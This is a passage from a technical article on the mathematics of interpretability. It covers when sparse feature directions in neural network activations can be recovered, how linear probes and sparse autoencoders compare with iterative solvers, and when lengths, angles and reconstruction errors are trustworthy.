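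These results concern the worst case, so a typical matrix could still be easy to check. Wang and colleagues studied certifiers that never accept a matrix without RIP and accept at least two thirds of random matrices. Computing the coherence works as such a certifier when d is at least of order k² log m/δ². They show that, if a certain problem of finding dense parts of graphs is hard, no efficient certifier works throughout a regime where d grows substantially more slowly than k². Their result requires δ to shrink towards zero.

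Ding and colleagues extended the result to any fixed δ and estimated the time required. Between k of order √d and k of order d/log m, a random matrix has RIP, but certifying it appears to take about

m^(k²/d)

steps, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. In 4,096 dimensions with a million features, k = 256 gives an exponent of 16, or 10⁹⁶ steps if we ignore those factors. An existing algorithm by Koiran and Zouzias achieves this rate.

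A certifier must accept a random matrix and reject one that has been altered to map a hidden sparse vector nearly to zero, so it must be able to tell the two apart. Ding and colleagues prove that a large class of algorithms, those based on low-degree polynomials in the matrix entries, cannot do this faster. Extending the result to all algorithms requires a conjecture.

Testing a sample of column groups can refute RIP but cannot confirm it. In the running case, the eigenvalues for 60 randomly chosen directions lie between about 0.77 and 1.26. A researcher who tests many such groups will find a distortion of about 0.26 nearly every time, well below √2 − 1. But δ_60 depends on the worst group among about 10²⁷⁸ groups of 60.

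Suppose 100 of the million directions are those described earlier, with mutual overlaps of −1/99. Any 60 of these, added together, have a squared length 60% below the sum of their squared lengths, so δ_60 is at least 0.6. With 50 active features, even uniqueness fails. Yet only about one in 55,000 random samples of 60 directions contains two or more of these 100, and an overlap of 0.01 between two directions would not look unusual. Blanchard and colleagues used algorithms that deliberately search for bad groups. These do better than random sampling, but they also give only lower bounds on the constants.

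### Trained directions

Theorems about random matrices do not apply to directions that training has chosen to reduce a loss. Such directions can violate RIP even at order 2. In the antipodal pairs of the 2022 toy models, the two directions cancel, so δ_2 = 1 and Candès's theorem does not cover even one active feature. Two related features with an overlap of 0.9 give δ_2 ≥ 0.9, which is also too large for the theorem, however well separated the other directions are.

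Recovery can succeed even when RIP fails. If there is no noise, basis pursuit still exactly recovers a single active feature when two feature directions have an overlap of 0.9. It also does so when two directions are opposite, provided that feature values cannot be negative and the search enforces that constraint.

Like near-orthogonality, RIP depends on the choice of coordinates. An invertible change of coordinates can alter δ_k but leaves the null space of A unchanged, so noiseless basis pursuit gives the same answers. A matrix that fails RIP in the network's own coordinates may therefore satisfy it in others. Shi and colleagues note that randomness is one way to obtain the property a recovery theorem requires, and that anyone applying such a theorem to a trained network has to check for that property directly.

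For one particular set of active features, that check is easy. Let z be the true feature values, and suppose there is a vector b with ⟨b, a_i⟩ = 1 for every feature with a positive value, −1 for every feature with a negative value, and something strictly between −1 and 1 for all the others. Then any other vector z′ that fits x satisfies

Σ|z′_i| ≥ Σ z′_i ⟨b, a_i⟩ = ⟨b, x⟩ = Σ|z_i|.

The two sums can be equal only if z′ is zero for every inactive feature. If the active directions are linearly independent, basis pursuit must therefore return z. In the three-direction example, b = (1, 0.5) proves this when features 1 and 3 are active with positive values. When features 1 and 2 are active instead, the only candidate is b = (1, 1), which fails because its inner product with a_3 is 1.4, greater than 1.

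A linear program can find b or establish that there is none. Someone who knew A could therefore draw many realistic sets of active features, run this check on each and estimate how often basis pursuit succeeds. If 1,000 independently drawn sets all pass, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This typical-case guarantee applies to the actual directions and does not assume they are random, but it requires the true representation vectors and a realistic distribution of active features and signs.

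## What do linear probes and sparse autoencoders miss?

A layer can contain a feature that a search for sparse solutions recovers but no linear probe detects. This can happen with just three feature directions, a_1 = (1, 0), a_2 = (0, 1) and a_3 = (0.6, 0.8). If only one feature is active at a time, with a value between 0 and 1, basis pursuit always identifies it. At value 0.5, feature 3 produces the activation vector (0.3, 0.4), which lies inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A linear probe's output at that point is a weighted average of its outputs at the corners, where feature 3 is inactive. Any threshold low enough to detect feature 3 therefore gives a false positive on at least one corner.

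In the running case, a linear readout can recover about 30 active features, compared with about 373 for basis pursuit on most noiseless inputs.

### Why one step is not enough

A standard sparse autoencoder computes each latent as

ReLU(⟨b_i, x⟩ + β_i),

which is a linear readout with a bias and a cutoff at zero. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes this as amortised sparse inference. Instead of solving a new optimisation problem for every activation vector, training fits one fast function to all of them. The accuracy lost in exchange for speed is the amortisation gap.

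A top-k encoder keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero, so its cutoff changes from input to input. This helps in the example at (0.3, 0.4), where the readings along the three directions are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and keeping only the largest gives the right answer. But each reading is still a single inner product, and when several features are active, an inactive feature can have a larger reading than an active one.

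O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a one-step ReLU encoder cannot exactly recover every sparse combination when m exceeds d and two or more features can be active. Ignoring the bias for simplicity, let C_ij = ⟨b_i, a_j⟩. If feature i alone has value 1, exact recovery requires C_ii = 1. If features i and j both have value 1, it requires C_ii + C_ij = 1, so C_ij must be 0. Exact recovery for every pair therefore requires C to be the identity matrix, which is impossible when m exceeds d.

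The ReLU can remove negative interference on an inactive feature, but not on an active one, whose positive reading it leaves unchanged. A top-k rule doesn't remove this interference either, because it doesn't change the readings it keeps.

The theorem is now mainly of historical interest because it rules out only perfect recovery of every combination. O'Neill and colleagues note that a one-step encoder may still succeed with high probability. Garg and colleagues' 2026 lower bound is more informative because it allows for errors.

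### Correcting the first guess

Iterative methods start from similar readings. They then reconstruct the activation vector from the current estimate and use the residual, the part left unexplained, to improve the estimate.

Suppose three features have directions a_1 = (1, 0, 0), a_2 = (0, 1, 0) and a_3 = (0.8, 0, 0.6). Only features 1 and 2 are active, with values 1 and 0.6, so x = (1, 0.6, 0). The readings along the three directions are 1, 0.6 and 0.8. Feature 3 is inactive, but its reading is 0.8 because its direction overlaps with that of feature 1. A one-step encoder that keeps the two largest readings therefore selects features 1 and 3 and misses feature 2.

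Matching pursuit chooses one feature at a time. It starts with the largest reading, gives feature 1 the value 1, and subtracts a_1 from x. The residual is (0, 0.6, 0), and its readings are 0, 0.6 and 0, so subtracting feature 1 has removed the false evidence for feature 3. The second step gives feature 2 the value 0.6, which reduces the residual to zero.

Iterative hard thresholding revises all the values together. At each step it adds the residual's readings to the current estimate, keeps the k largest results and sets any negative ones to zero. With k = 2 and a step size of 1, it needs three steps:

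| Step | Residual | Estimate plus readings | After keeping two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.6, 0) | (1, 0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0, 0.8) |
| 2 | (−0.64, 0.6, −0.48) | (0.36, 0.6, 0) | (0.36, 0.6, 0) |
| 3 | (0.64, 0, 0) | (1, 0.6, 0.51) | (1, 0.6, 0) |

The first step makes the same mistake as the one-step encoder, and the second corrects it. With three features in three dimensions, better probes would also have solved this example. When m exceeds d, no set of probes removes all the interference, but an iterative method can still correct for it.

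*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that matching pursuit has a weakness when active directions overlap. Suppose two active features have values 1 and 0.5 and their directions overlap by 0.6. Matching pursuit first assigns 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3 to the stronger feature, then assigns only 0.32 to the weaker one, and it doesn't revise the first value. Iterative thresholding keeps adjusting both values and approaches 1 and 0.5.

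Other versions of iterative thresholding shrink every value towards zero by a fixed amount at each step instead of keeping a fixed number. One of them, FISTA, minimises

½‖x − Aẑ‖² + λ Σ|ẑ_i|,

which is closely related to basis pursuit but tolerates noise. It typically takes 100 steps or more. LISTA, a learned version, uses only 10 to 20 steps and trains the matrices and thresholds for each one, so it is itself a neural network with one layer per step.

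O'Neill and colleagues compared one-step and iterative methods on synthetic data with 16 features, three of them active, in eight dimensions. They matched each learned latent to a true feature and measured the correlation. When the directions had to be learned as well, an iterative method scored more than 10% higher than the sparse autoencoder.

On activations from GPT-2, the iterative method had no such advantage. O'Neill and colleagues asked one language model to explain 500 latents from each method and another to use the explanations to predict where each latent would be active. The median score was about 0.6 for both the sparse autoencoder and the iterative method, and 0.83 for an autoencoder whose encoder had an extra hidden layer. They suspect they trained the iterative method poorly, and the result doesn't settle whether more accurate inference makes latents easier to interpret.

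### New combinations of features

A probe or encoder fitted to data also depends on which features occurred together in that data. As with "Beatles" earlier, a probe may partly detect features that usually accompany its target feature, and training doesn't penalize interference from features that never occur with the target. A solver that is given the feature directions treats each input separately and doesn't rely on these patterns.

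Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in which active features had random values between 0 and 1. The task was to tell whether feature 1 was above 0.5. In training, feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list, and in the test it appeared only with features from the second half.

FISTA with the true directions was about 97% accurate at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, so the activations still contained the information needed to answer correctly. In a setting with 47 dimensions and 100 features, ten of them active, FISTA reached 88% with directions it had learned from 1,000 or more samples. A linear probe reached 68%, and every sparse autoencoder did worse than the probe.

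The autoencoders recovered the true features poorly mainly because of the directions they learned, rather than their one-step encoders. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced an autoencoder's encoder with FISTA but kept its learned directions, the correlation with the true features stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. When FISTA used directions learned by its own procedure, the correlation was between 0.75 and 0.95. With 5,000 features, neither procedure found the right directions.

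They conclude that learning the directions is the bottleneck. A better solver can fix only errors of inference, and many of the autoencoders' directions were wrong. Their results are not entirely consistent, however, because replacing the encoder did help in one set of experiments, especially on new combinations.

These failures on new combinations occurred on synthetic data with random directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues could not repeat the test on a language model because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts. They did compare the methods on eight ordinary text-classification tasks, using activations from Gemma-2-2B. A linear probe missed very little on these tasks, which involve familiar combinations. Its average accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 95.8% for FISTA with learned directions and 94.6% for a top-k autoencoder.

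### Autoencoders with iterative encoders

An autoencoder can use an iterative method as its encoder and learn its directions by training through the steps. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) did this with matching pursuit in *From Flat to Hierarchical* and called the result MP-SAE. An additional step never increases the reconstruction error, so a researcher can add steps after training. Top-k autoencoders often got worse when the number of active latents differed from the number used in training.

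A synthetic test of MP-SAE used 20 concepts arranged in a tree. Each child's direction was orthogonal to its parent's but overlapped with its siblings'. Standard sparse autoencoders learned child directions that were tilted towards the parents'. MP-SAE recovered both levels of the tree when the overlap between siblings was low or moderate, but not when it was high.

On four image models, MP-SAE explained more variance than standard autoencoders with the same number of active latents. Its directions had a higher cumulative coherence overall, but those active on the same input overlapped less. So a dictionary can score poorly on the measures used for uniform guarantees and still cause little interference on real inputs. Costa and colleagues present MP-SAE as a tool for studying hierarchical features and do not claim it is better in general.

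Vompa used iterative hard thresholding instead. The resulting IHT-SAE refines the output of a top-k encoder using learned step sizes. Vompa tested it on the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, allowing 32 active latents. The loss columns below show how much the model's prediction error increases when reconstructions replace the original activations.

| Encoder | CLIP, R² | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
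|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, one step | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 refinements | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 refinements | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

Both iterative methods helped on the image model. On the language model, 16 rounds of thresholding did worse than no refinement, while matching pursuit cut the added loss by more than half for the same computation. Vompa attributes this to a few very large coefficients in language-model activations, which matching pursuit subtracts before it looks for weaker features. The best decoder therefore depends on how feature values are distributed, which recovery theorems for arbitrary sparse vectors do not account for.

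### Can the model use what a solver finds?

The next layer of the network cannot run an iterative solver on the activations, as an outside observer can. It begins with a linear map followed by a nonlinearity, so each of its neurons has much the same limits as a one-step encoder. A feature that only an iterative method can recover may therefore have no influence on the model's behaviour. In that case, researchers who found it would learn about the information in the activations but not about the model's computation.

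O'Neill and colleagues say this concern is why researchers gave sparse autoencoders such simple encoders. They consider the restriction excessive because many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation produce the activations. That only partly answers the concern, because the complexity of the earlier layers doesn't determine what the later ones can read.

A better answer is that later layers can divide the work. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, adds its output to the activation vector. In the three-feature example, a neuron that detects feature 1 could perform one step of matching pursuit by adding −a_1 to that vector, so that feature 1 would no longer cause the next layer to falsely detect feature 3.

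Vompa cites a 2025 proof by Liu and others that transformers can implement iterative algorithms like LISTA to solve sparse recovery problems presented in their context. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that language models learn them or apply them to their own features. Vompa says it is unknown how much language models do this.

Size is another obstacle. A direct implementation for a million features would update a million values at every step, but a feed-forward layer in a model with 4,096 dimensions typically has about 16,000 neurons. The model would have to correct for only some features or store the intermediate values in superposition too.

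A failed linear probe at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a feature or cannot use it. Probing later layers is a natural next test, because the feature may become linearly readable there. If only about 30 features are active in a layer of this size, this limitation matters less, since linear readouts already work on most inputs.

### Readable but unused features

Linear probes can also find features that the model never uses. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied layers that receive m binary features, only a few of them active. They asked whether a linear readout of the layer's output could recover the logical AND of every pair, which is 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise.

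A single layer of ReLU neurons with random weights is provably enough. For a fixed error and a fixed limit on active features, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m.

To read the AND of features i and j, the probe adds the outputs of neurons whose weights on the two features have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the rest. If only feature i is active, a neuron's output does not depend on its weight on feature j, so the sum averages to zero. If both are active, their effects reinforce each other in the added neurons and partly cancel in the subtracted ones, so the sum is positive.

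Suppose there are 4,096 neurons with Gaussian weights and no other features are active. A suitably scaled probe then reads about 1 when both features are active and about 0 when only one is, with a typical error below 0.07.

This network hasn't learned to compute any particular AND, and no later layer uses one. A probe for "the text is in French and about cooking" could therefore succeed on a language model that never uses the combination. The theorem assumes that the layer receives each feature as a separate input, so it doesn't directly describe layers whose inputs are in superposition. For those, Hänni and colleagues construct suitable weights by hand. They see the result for random weights as a sign that real networks may compute this way. That is compatible with the warning about probes, because a trained network could use some of these ANDs and not the rest.

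Perfect probe accuracy does not guarantee that the next layer could use a feature. Hänni and colleagues show that linear thresholds can detect each of two features perfectly, but with margins so small that no linear threshold can compute their AND, even after another layer. If each probe's reading is within ε of the feature's true value of 0 or 1, a single neuron computing ReLU(reading 1 + reading 2 − 1) gives the AND to within 2ε. Researchers should therefore report a probe's margin as well as its accuracy.

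On Shi and colleagues' scale of claims about features, a successful probe supports only claims near the lower end. Claims near the upper end require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. A useful first check is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, which shows how accurate the probe can be when the network has learned nothing.

An intervention also needs a control. Adding t·a_i to the activation vector changes the reading of every other feature j by t⟨b_j, a_i⟩, so a change in behaviour may be due to one of those features rather than feature i. Comparing the effect with the effects of equally large changes along other directions helps rule this out.

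## When can vector lengths, angles and reconstruction errors be trusted?

When researchers compare an intervention with equally large changes along other directions, they assume that the length of a change measures how much it matters. They also infer that a long activation vector means much feature activity, that a small reconstruction error means little is missing, and that a small cosine means two features are unrelated. When they delete a direction from the activations, they treat the result as the same model without one feature. Sparsity and near-orthogonality justify parts of these inferences, under conditions that are easy to overlook.

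### What length measures

Under the restricted isometry property (RIP), if at most k features are active, ‖x‖² equals Σz_i² to within a relative error of δ_k. Squared length therefore measures the features' total squared value, not how many are active. One feature with value 5 produces about the same length as 25 features with value 1.

Nobody can verify δ_30 in the running case, but for a typical group of 30 random directions, the squared length of the combined vector differs from the sum of the features' squared values by at most about 18%, whatever those values are. When all the values are 1, the typical error is 2%.

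Distances between activation vectors need RIP of order 2k, because the difference between two k-sparse vectors can have 2k nonzero entries. The antipodal pair shows why order k is not enough. With one active feature it preserves every length exactly, yet feature 1 at value 1 and feature 2 at value −1 produce the same activation vector. If δ_2k is small, inner products are reliable as well:

|⟨Az, Az′⟩ − ⟨z, z′⟩| ≤ δ_2k ‖z‖ ‖z′‖.

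If two inputs each have 30 features at value 1 and share 15 of them, their activation vectors should then have a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

### Dense feature values can cancel

These guarantees fail when many features have small nonzero values. The matrix A maps m dimensions to d, so its null space has at least m − d dimensions, or 995,904 in the running example. Every vector of feature values in the null space produces an activation vector of zero.

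In some of these vectors, one feature is active and the rest are almost zero. For example, feature i can be 1 and every other feature j can be −(d/m)⟨a_i, a_j⟩, which is typically about 0.00006 in size. The random directions nearly form a tight frame, so the million tiny contributions add up to roughly −a_i and cancel most of feature i's contribution. Adjusting the values slightly makes the cancellation exact, so the activation vector can be zero even though feature i is fully active. If feature i is 0 instead, the same tiny values produce an activation vector of length about 1, even though all million features are close to inactive.

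In trained language models, a vector's length often reflects massive activations, a small number of extremely large values that early layers write at a few token positions. These values draw attention to those tokens and depend little on the input. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the middle layers of ten models and found that massive activations made a single direction account for 70 to 99.9% of the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text lowered that direction's share from 97 to 3%, so a very long vector in that model mostly marks the start of a text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7% when the first token was left out.

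### What a small residual can hide

Explained variance is the R² of a reconstructed activation vector. Suppose 100 features have orthogonal directions and equal variance, so each accounts for 1% of the total. A reconstruction that explains 99% of the variance could omit one feature entirely, or it could include all 100 with a typical error in each of one tenth of that feature's standard deviation.

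Rare features are even easier to lose. If each of the 100 features has value 1 on 10% of inputs, and one more feature has value 1 on one input in 10,000, leaving out the rare feature removes about 0.001% of the variance.

A small residual does rule out missing features under stronger conditions. Suppose the true directions are known, and both the true values z and the estimate ẑ are k-sparse. Then RIP gives

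‖z − ẑ‖² ≤ ‖x − Aẑ‖²/(1 − δ_2k).

Missing a feature of value 1 makes the left side at least 1. If δ_2k is 0.4, a residual with squared length below 0.6 therefore means that no such feature was missed. For an input with 30 features at value 1, this threshold is about 2% of the squared length of x. The residual must meet the threshold on each input, because an average of 2% can include large errors on a few inputs.

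Sparse autoencoders can reconstruct activations well even when they have learned the wrong directions. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test by Korznikov and others that used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and dictionaries of the same size. Two types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. In another synthetic benchmark, matching-pursuit encoders reconstructed activations well but scored poorly on finding features, because they used the overlaps between true directions to reduce the error. MP-SAE's better reconstructions on real models are therefore weak evidence that it finds the models' features.

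A dominant direction makes explained variance still less informative. Let w be its share of the variance. Autoencoders reconstruct this component almost perfectly, so

unexplained share of the total ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of the rest.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The total-variance score therefore understated the error outside that direction by a factor of about 890. Removing the dominant component before training and adding it back afterwards reduced this error by 34% in Qwen and by 1 to 5% in the other models they tested.

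An autoencoder's reconstruction error is also far from random. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted linear maps that predict this error from the original activation vector. Across autoencoders for Gemma 2, the maps explained between 15 and 72% of the error's variance. Linear predictions of the error's squared length were more accurate, with an R² usually between 0.7 and 0.95. Larger autoencoders mostly had high errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

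In the middle layers, the part of the residual that no linear map could predict stayed roughly constant as the number of latents grew at a fixed sparsity. Replacing the encoder with an iterative one reduced total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but barely changed this part. Engels and colleagues suspect that it contains few features that a larger autoencoder could learn, in which case making autoencoders larger will not remove it.

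### Angles and shared offsets

A small cosine between two representation vectors is weak evidence that the features are unrelated. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, and the 2022 toy models represented correlated features in orthogonal directions when they had enough dimensions. A large cosine between two latents may mean that the autoencoder split one feature in two, or that all the directions share a common component.

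Garg and colleagues use a common component to show how little linear recovery requires of these angles. They start with m + 2 unit vectors of coherence μ, called c_1, …, c_m, a\* and b\*, and define

a_i = c_i + λa\*, b_i = c_i + λb\*.

Every representation vector contains the same offset λa\*, and every probe contains the offset λb\*. The inner products that determine the readout are

⟨b_i, a_j⟩ = ⟨c_i, c_j⟩ + λ⟨c_i, a\*⟩ + λ⟨b\*, c_j⟩ + λ²⟨b\*, a\*⟩.

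When i = j, the first term is 1. The other terms are small because a\* and b\* are nearly orthogonal to each other and to every c_i. The total error is at most k(1 + λ)²μ, so for a fixed λ the readout still works with d of order k² log m.

The cosine between two representation vectors is close to λ²/(1 + λ²), and the cosine between a feature's representation vector and its own probe is close to 1/(1 + λ²). At λ = 3 these are 0.9 and 0.1, so the readout recovers every feature even though all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction and each probe is almost perpendicular to the vector it is meant to detect.

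This arrangement can avoid the increase in required dimensions given by Garg and colleagues' bound, which is a factor of (1 + λ)⁴, or 256 at λ = 3. If a\* and b\* each have their own coordinate axis, and the c_i are random directions in the remaining 4,094 dimensions, the last three terms vanish. The readout of a million features then works almost exactly as well as in the running case.

Lengths and cosines between activation vectors become nearly useless, however. The activation vector is now

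x = Σ z_i c_i + λ(Σ z_i) a\*.

With 30 features at value 1 and λ = 3, the activation vector's squared length is about 30 + 9 × 900 = 8,130, almost all of it from the offset. The activation vectors of two inputs with no active features in common have a cosine similarity of 0.996. If features are active independently, 90% of the variance lies along a\*, so a reconstruction that uses only this direction explains that much of it without identifying any features. Removing the component along a\* restores the original geometry.

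Real models don't necessarily contain an offset of this kind. Massive activations have a different origin but can distort cosines in a similar way. Delisle and Tan cite a 2021 study by Timkey and van Schijndel, in which a few dimensions dominated the cosine similarity between language models' representations of words in context.

A shared offset could also explain why Engels and colleagues found that a linear map predicts the squared length of an activation vector almost perfectly from the vector itself. They consider this reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis. For features with values 0 and 1, squared length is roughly the number of active features. But if a million features were independent and had random directions, a linear map could explain only about d/m, or 0.4%, of the variation in that number. An offset would make the number directly readable along a\*. Correlated features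 or massive activations might do so too.

### Restoring the expected geometry

The unusual angles depend on long vectors. In the example with λ = 3, every representation vector and probe has length √10, or about 3.2, although their inner product is only about 1. Garg and colleagues prove that limiting the lengths limits the angles. If no representation vector or probe is longer than γ, and every reading is within ε of the true value, then

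cos(a_i, b_i) ≥ (1 − ε)/γ².

This follows because ⟨b_i, a_i⟩ must exceed 1 − ε, while the product of the two lengths is at most γ².

Suppose all the vectors have length exactly 1. Then a_i lies close to b_i, while any other a_j has an inner product with b_i of less than ε in size. The vectors a_i and a_j must therefore point in different directions, with a cosine of at most

ε + √(1 − (1 − ε)²).

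The limit is 0.15 at ε = 0.01 and 0.54 at ε = 0.1. At the running case's tolerance of 1/2, it exceeds 1, so it excludes nothing. Linear recovery therefore guarantees that the representation vectors are nearly orthogonal only when the readings are accurate and both sets of vectors are short.

Rescaling the representation vectors to unit length does not help, because the probes must then become longer to keep ⟨b_i, a_i⟩ near 1. Applying this result to a sparse autoencoder therefore requires both the decoder directions, which play the role of representation vectors, and the encoder weights, which play the role of probes. Garg and colleagues note that researchers have been unsure which of the two sets contains a feature's "true" direction. In their framework, each feature has both a representation vector and a probe.

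### What happens when a direction is removed

To remove a feature, researchers often project out its direction, replacing x with x − ⟨a_i, x⟩a_i for a unit-length a_i. This also changes every feature whose direction overlaps a_i. If a_j also has unit length and ⟨a_i, a_j⟩ = ρ, the projection removes a fraction ρ² of a_j's squared length.

The "cat" and "happy" features from the start had a_cat = (1, 0), a_happy = (0.6, 0.8) and the probe b_cat = (1, −0.75). Here ρ is 0.6, so projecting out the "cat" direction removes 36% of the squared length of "happy". A readout of "happy" along its own direction falls from 1 to 0.64, although the better probe b_happy = (0, 1.25) still reads 1. Other ways of removing "cat" have different side effects:

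| Operation | "Cat" alone becomes | "Happy" alone becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Project out a_cat | (0, 0) | (0, 0.8) |
| Project out b_cat | (0.36, 0.48) | (0.6, 0.8), unchanged |
| Subtract ⟨b_cat, x⟩ a_cat | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8), unchanged |

Projecting out the probe direction leaves "happy" unchanged but turns "cat" into 0.6 times "happy". Removing exactly one feature requires both the probe and the representation vector. When features outnumber dimensions, even an edit that uses both disturbs other features somewhat, because the probe picks up interference.

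In the running case, deleting one direction does little harm. A typical other feature loses 0.02% of its squared length, and the worst affected loses about 0.6%. But the losses add up, and deleting 1,000 of the million directions removes about 1,000/4,096, or 24%, of each remaining feature's squared length.

Setting one latent of an autoencoder to zero can also do damage when that latent cancels part of another latent's contribution. Suppose the dominant direction is the first axis, and an autoencoder builds the vector (6, 0) from two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at value 5, so that their second coordinates cancel. Without the second latent, the reconstruction is (3, 4), which has a large component along the second axis that was not in the activation.

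Delisle and Tan found this kind of cancellation in trained autoencoders. They ranked latents by how much the model's prediction error rose when they set each one to zero, and studied the top 50. In four models, removing only the part of each latent's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100% of the average increase in error. In five models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 had no close match in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. A large effect from deleting a latent may therefore reflect the autoencoder's training run more than the model being studied.

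One latent along the first axis is as accurate as the cancelling pair, so reconstruction error cannot favour the simpler solution. But the single latent needs a value of only 6, while the pair needs a total of 10. In GPT-2, adding a penalty on the sum of latent values raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

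### Equal lengths, unequal effects

The effect of an activation change on the model's output depends on the later layers as well as on the change's length. For a small change e, the output changes by approximately Je, where the Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. The length of Je can range from zero, if J maps e to zero, to the length of e times J's largest singular value.

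In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared autoencoder errors with random errors of the same length in GPT-2. The autoencoder errors changed the model's predictions much more, which many took as a sign that autoencoders were missing something important. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) replied that the random errors were a poor comparison because they spread evenly over all directions, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. When they drew random errors with the same covariance as real activations, the gap largely disappeared in the layer they studied most closely, though the result varied between layers. The two kinds of random error had very different effects at equal length.

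An error's length predicts its effect on the model better when the errors being compared are of a similar kind. Engels and colleagues split an autoencoder's residual into a linearly predictable part and the remainder. They added back each part separately and measured how much of the model's lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size. Residual size can therefore help compare similar autoencoders at the same layer, but it cannot establish that a particular feature is present.

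The direction with the most variance can have almost no effect on a model's output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained some autoencoders to preserve GPT-2's output instead of its activations. A map of the latents at layer 10 contained a cluster whose directions all pointed partly away from the direction of greatest variance. It held 593 latents from a standard autoencoder but only two from one trained to preserve the output and the activations of later layers.

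Braun and colleagues then replaced the component along this direction with its value from another text, at every token position except the first. This changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 highest-variance directions. Hundreds of the standard autoencoder's latents had therefore represented a component whose exact value after the first token hardly affected the model's predictions.

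A component with little variance can also have a large effect. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens. It uses the Jacobian, averaged over many texts, to find the direction that most increases a model's chance of producing a given word or word fragment in its vocabulary, now or later. They split the activation pattern for a concept into a combination of 16 such directions and a remainder. The combination contained a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance.

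In the test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model answered, they swapped the pattern for the chosen item with the pattern for another. Swapping the small component put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Swapping the lens directions succeeded in 88%. When they prevented the remainder from influencing the relevant lens directions in later layers, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

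The researchers scaled all the changes to the same length, which enlarged the small component nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment therefore compares effects per unit of length, not each component's contribution at its natural size. The directions also came from a method for finding effects on the model's words, so a large effect on naming an item is partly expected. Shi and colleagues add that the study used proprietary models and that they found no independent replication of it.

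The low share of variance is less surprising given that a direction selected by averaging Jacobians can explain an arbitrarily small or large share, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. Suppose activations have variance 99 along one axis and 1 along another, and later layers respond only to the second. The method selects the second axis, which explains 1% of the variance. If later layers respond only to the first, the selected direction explains 99%.

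The effect also depends on which behaviour the researchers test. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the lens components, the model still wrote fluently and parsed its input, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning. The other 93% of a concept's variance may therefore matter a lot for tasks other than naming the concept.

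## When can the feature directions be identified from activations?

The recovery theorems of compressed sensing assume the matrix A is known. For a language model, researchers have only activation vectors and must estimate both A and the feature values. In the running case, A contains about four billion numbers. Dictionary learning tries to find directions whose sparse combinations reproduce the data, and sparse autoencoders are one way to do this. Dictionary learning can recover the true directions only if no other set of directions fits the data equally well.

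At best, activations identify a dictionary up to order, sign and scale, but this ambiguity is harmless. Renumbering the features leaves every activation vector unchanged, and so does doubling a_i while halving z_i, or reversing the sign of both. Giving every direction length 1 fixes the scale, and requiring feature values to be non-negative fixes the sign.

Without sparsity, many more sets of feature directions would fit the same activations. For any invertible m × m matrix R, the directions AR⁻¹ with feature values Rz produce the same activations as A with z. Most choices of R turn a vector with 30 nonzero entries into one with a million, so a limit on the number of active features rules out those choices.

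### How combinations reveal a direction

Suppose exactly two features are active on each input. Inputs with features 1 and 2 lie in the plane that contains a_1 and a_2, and inputs with features 1 and 3 lie in another plane. The two planes meet in the line through a_1, so enough inputs to find both planes are enough to find that direction. With k active features, the planes become k-dimensional subspaces. The subspaces for two groups of features that share only feature i meet in the line through a_i if any 2k representation vectors are linearly independent. When A is known, sparse solutions are unique only if the same condition holds.

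Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) and Hillar and Sommer (2015) proved the classical uniqueness theorems. As Peng and colleagues summarise them, if features occur in combinations that are varied enough, only one dictionary of the true size fits the data with the true k.

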